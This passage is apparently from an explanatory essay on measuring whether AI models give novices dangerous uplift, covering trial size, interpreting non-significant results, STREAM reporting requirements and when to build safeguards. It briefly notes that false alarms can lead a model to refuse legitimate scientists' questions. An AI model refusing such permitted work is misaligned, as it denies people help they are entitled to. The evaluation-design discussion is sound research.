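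The measure should depend on the threat. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that a pass-or-fail result might be enough for one kind of attacker, while the amount of a harmless substitute produced would be more informative for another. They prefer measurements to an observer's opinion that the result was "high".

They also recommend dividing a long task into parts that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. In their own pilot, only four of the ten participants reached the third day on the first attempt, one without AI and three with it. All four succeeded, so the pilot revealed almost nothing about whether AI helps with that day's work. Letting everyone start each part with suitable materials would have provided ten results instead of four. But it would not have shown how many people could complete the whole task unaided, so a trial may need both kinds of measurement.

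Milestones for partial progress also need careful placement. Before the trial, the Active Site team registered an intermediate milestone for each task, and the AI group did better on all of them except the one for producing a virus. But the milestones came late in each task, so they couldn't separate people who had made a good start from people who had made none.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest that, if the internet-only group finds a task too easy, testers add obstacles that people without AI might struggle to diagnose, such as a time limit or missing supplies. This suggestion is riskier, because choosing an obstacle to defeat the control group builds some uplift into the result. Any obstacle should be one that a real attacker would probably face.

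### How large a trial needs to be

Before collecting data, researchers should choose one main outcome and the smallest effect that would matter. The trial guidelines call for both so that nobody can later pick the most striking outcome or decide that a disappointing effect is large enough to matter. Choosing the smallest effect requires a judgment about consequences. For example, it might be the smallest gain that would lead a company to add a safeguard.

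That choice determines the sample size. For two success rates, p₁ with AI and p₀ without it, the approximate number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 7.85 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. If the invented password example counted people instead of passwords, a trial would need about 20 people per group to detect a rise from 2 to 33 percent, and about 3,800 per group to detect a rise from 30 to 33 percent. Strong baselines make trials much more expensive because they leave a smaller effect to detect. Researchers can test passwords by the million, but a laboratory trial with 7,600 people isn't realistic.

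The guidelines recommend a stricter threshold of 0.5 percent for new claims about the effects of AI, because false positives in early studies would set bad precedents. At that threshold, the multiplier rises from 7.85 to about 13.3, and the larger trial would need 6,400 people per group. According to the guidelines, a trial with 30 people per group has less than a 20 percent chance of detecting a moderate effect, and if it does detect one, it will usually overestimate its size.

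The stricter threshold is sensible for a company that wants to advertise that its model makes workers more productive. It fits a test for dangerous uses less well because, like OpenAI's 2024 correction for multiple tests, it makes real dangers easier to miss. An evaluator could reasonably use it to decide whether to announce that a model provides uplift, but not whether to take precautions.

According to the guidelines, testing whether an effect differs between two groups, such as novices and experts, takes about four times as many people as detecting the effect itself. A trial that finds a significant effect in novices but not in experts hasn't shown that the effects differ, especially if it tested fewer experts.

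Researchers also need to limit how many chances they have to find an effect. One example in the guidelines is a study with 12 outcomes and four subgroups. Testing each combination separately takes 48 tests, and about two of them would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance even if there were no real effects. If the researchers name the main outcome in advance, they can treat the other 47 results as leads for later research rather than findings.

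A large number of answers can also make a sample look bigger than it is. Ten people answered most of Zhang and colleagues' questions, but a hundred answers from one person are weak evidence of how much AI would help somebody else. Those ten people alternated between working with and without AI, rather than switching in random order. This is a reasonable design, but it protects less against chance patterns in the order of the tasks.

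### When no significant difference is found

A result without statistical significance can mean that AI makes little difference, or that the trial was too small to tell. The interval around the estimate distinguishes the two. Suppose researchers have decided in advance that a gain of 5 percentage points would matter:

| Estimated gain (95% interval) | Statistically significant? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
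| +12 points (+8 to +16) | Yes | The gain is large enough to matter |
| +3 points (+2 to +4) | Yes | There is a gain, but it is too small to matter |
| +1 point (−2 to +4) | No | Any gain is too small to matter |
| +1 point (−10 to +12) | No | The trial can't answer the question |

The third and fourth trials have the same estimate, and both would appear in a summary as "no significant difference", but only the third is reassuring. By this standard, the Active Site trial is like the fourth because its interval reaches +6.9 points, though it would be reassuring if only a gain of 10 points mattered.

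For researchers who want to show that an effect is small, the guidelines suggest *equivalence testing*. Unlike a standard test, it starts by assuming that the effect is large enough to matter, then checks whether the data rule that out. This takes a large sample. If 30 percent of people succeed with or without AI, a trial needs about 1,300 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of ruling out a gain of 5 percentage points.

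How researchers treat people who drop out or don't use the AI also affects the estimate. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions as not completing the tasks. This is part of an *intention-to-treat* analysis, which compares everyone offered AI with everyone not offered it. Counting dropouts this way keeps the results from looking better just because people who struggled left. The measured gain shrinks when some people offered AI don't use it, just as it does when some of the control group use AI. The smaller figure is the right estimate of what giving people access does, but a determined attacker will probably use whatever helps. The guidelines therefore recommend also estimating the effect among people who actually used the AI.

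One good trial rarely establishes the size of an effect. The guidelines cite evidence from the social and behavioural sciences that repeated studies typically find effects less than half the size of those in the original studies. The guidelines are also new, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research on AI.

### Words for the result

The guidelines avoid "uplift" as a main label partly because it assumes that AI helps, which they say can bias a study's design and analysis as well as its report. The phrase "human uplift study" also doesn't show whether the researchers assigned people at random, what outcome they measured or what they compared AI with. The guidelines prefer to call such a study a randomised trial of the effect of a named AI system on a named outcome, for a stated group of people and compared with a stated alternative.

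The Active Site trial built an expected direction into its analysis. Its main statistical test was one-sided, so it could detect only an increase in success from AI. This is defensible in a safety trial, because the danger is that AI helps would-be attackers, and a one-sided test is better at detecting that help. But it can't show whether AI made novices perform worse. The trial's interval is more useful for that question because it covers both directions.

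For reporting a result, the guidelines offer a sentence with blanks. The writer fills in the people and the task, the kind of AI access, the estimated change with its interval, the alternative and the period of the study, and then says how far the result applies. PassGAN's best-known result was not a trial with people, but it becomes much clearer in a similar form:

On unseen RockYou passwords of up to ten characters, 362 million Best64 guesses alone matched 31.8 percent. Adding 7 billion PassGAN guesses raised the share to 48.0 percent.

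The abstract's "51 to 73 percent more passwords" includes this result. The longer version gives the budgets and ends with the weakness that Weir had to point out.

Different claims also need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can do the task | Its success rate, with the conditions and budget | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
| It beats a default tool | Both methods on the same test at the same budget, with the settings named | FLA against Hashcat's stock rules |
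| It beats a tuned tool | The same, after a skilled person has set up the older tool, preferably at several budgets | FLA against a well-configured PCFG |
| It helps novices | Similar novices with and without AI, with both success rates and an interval | Zhang and colleagues' computer tasks |
| It raises real-world risk | Evidence of uplift, plus estimates of how many people would try, what else would stop them and how defenders would respond | No trial can show this alone |

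Evidence for one row doesn't automatically support the next. The last row depends on facts about attackers and defences that testing the model can't reveal. Showing that AI does *not* raise risk requires the same facts, so a company can't do it with a low benchmark score or a small trial.

### What evaluators should disclose

Readers can check such claims only if the evaluator publishes enough detail. STREAM, which its developers wrote after consulting 23 experts, lists 28 requirements for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models. They fall into six groups:

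| Group | Examples of what the report must state |
|---|---|
| Threat | Who might misuse the model, how, and what score would cause concern |
| Test | The number and type of questions, and how graders marked the answers |
| Getting the best from the model | The version tested, active safeguards, tools and limits on time or tokens |
| Model's results | Average or best scores, uncertainty and number of runs |
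| Baseline | Who the human participants were, their scores, time, resources and incentives |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, and any serious disagreements |

STREAM's baseline requirements address much of what went wrong with PassGAN. STREAM notes that people who lack time, tools or motivation will produce an artificially low baseline, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why and offer another comparison. STREAM accepts comparisons with other models in some cases but warns that a series of such comparisons can hide a worrying level of ability.

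Human baselines often fall short of this. Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models and concluded that the methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM, a standard all three had helped to write, to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Even so, of the 23 requirements that applied, seven were not met by any of the reports. None gave an example question or stated what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

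Two cases from Reed and colleagues show how a missing detail can change what a score means. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the others. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so that comparison favours the model. In the o3 report, o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59 percent on a virology test with one correct answer per question. The improvement appeared only on a harder version, where several answers could be correct and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35.

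STREAM covers benchmark tests, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions, and gives only preliminary advice on trials with people. It advises researchers running such trials to describe how they chose the task and recruited participants, and what experience and training the participants had with AI. Researchers should also name the models, say whether safeguards were on, and explain how they kept the control group from using AI. If the trial is small, they should say which effects it was too small to detect.

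Full publication could help attackers. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, says evaluators may need to withhold dangerous data, ways of getting around safeguards, and test questions that could end up in a model's training data. STREAM proposes giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing that body's statement about them. This is better than asking readers to trust the developer, but it depends on the body having the time and expertise to check the details. These reasons for withholding information would not justify hiding how long the control group had or what tools it could use.

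A report can meet every STREAM requirement and still describe a bad test, because the standard covers only the quality of reporting.

### False alarms and false reassurance

Weak baselines tend to make an evaluation overstate the danger. An evaluation can also miss a real danger because its sample is small, the model is tested with its safeguards on, or participants never learn to use the model well.

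A false alarm has real costs. A company may delay a useful model or make it refuse legitimate questions from scientists, and people may take the next warning less seriously. False reassurance could cost far more if it allows an attack, but that doesn't make every precaution worthwhile. A simple rule is to act when

probability of danger × harm the safeguard would prevent > cost of the safeguard

If the harm would be 50 times the cost of acting, acting is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is above 2 percent. An evaluator who waited for statistical proof would often wait too long, because a small trial may not show dangerous uplift even when it is quite likely.

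The weakness of this rule is that nobody knows very well how large the harm would be, so anyone who assumes a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any restriction on almost no evidence. The rule is still useful because it separates judgments about probability, which a trial can improve, from judgments about the harm and the burden of precautions, which the public can debate. It also favours less burdensome precautions over more burdensome ones when the evidence is weak.

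A senior author on the Active Site trial, writing for METR, argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial proves they need them. Good safeguards take months to develop, and four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. A company that started work only after a worrying result would have to rush the safeguards or delay its release. Using safeguards early also lets developers find and fix cases where a safeguard blocks harmless questions, which can reduce the harm from a false alarm.

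This argument separates two decisions that need different amounts of evidence. Starting to develop a safeguard costs money but little else, so a plausible danger is enough to justify it. Requiring the safeguard to work reliably for every user is a bigger step and needs more evidence. The author suggests deciding beforehand which trial results would trigger that step. STREAM similarly requires reports to state what evidence would have led to a higher risk rating. One of its sample passages lists five warning signs, including a gain of at least 30 percentage points for novices, and the rating rises if three of them appear.

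A trial can also underestimate what a model will eventually add. Users may need months to learn how to get the most from it, and other companies may build tools that make it more useful. The METR piece therefore treats trials as one source of evidence among several, even though the Active Site result led some people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

How much evidence of safety a company needs before releasing a model depends partly on whether it can fix the safeguards afterward. If the model runs only on the company's own servers and a trial reveals a problem, the company can strengthen the safeguards for everyone. The METR piece suggests that a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable in that case, as long as misuse is unlikely and the potential harm isn't too severe. A company that publishes a model's weights can't change the copies people have already downloaded,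 so it needs much better evidence before release.
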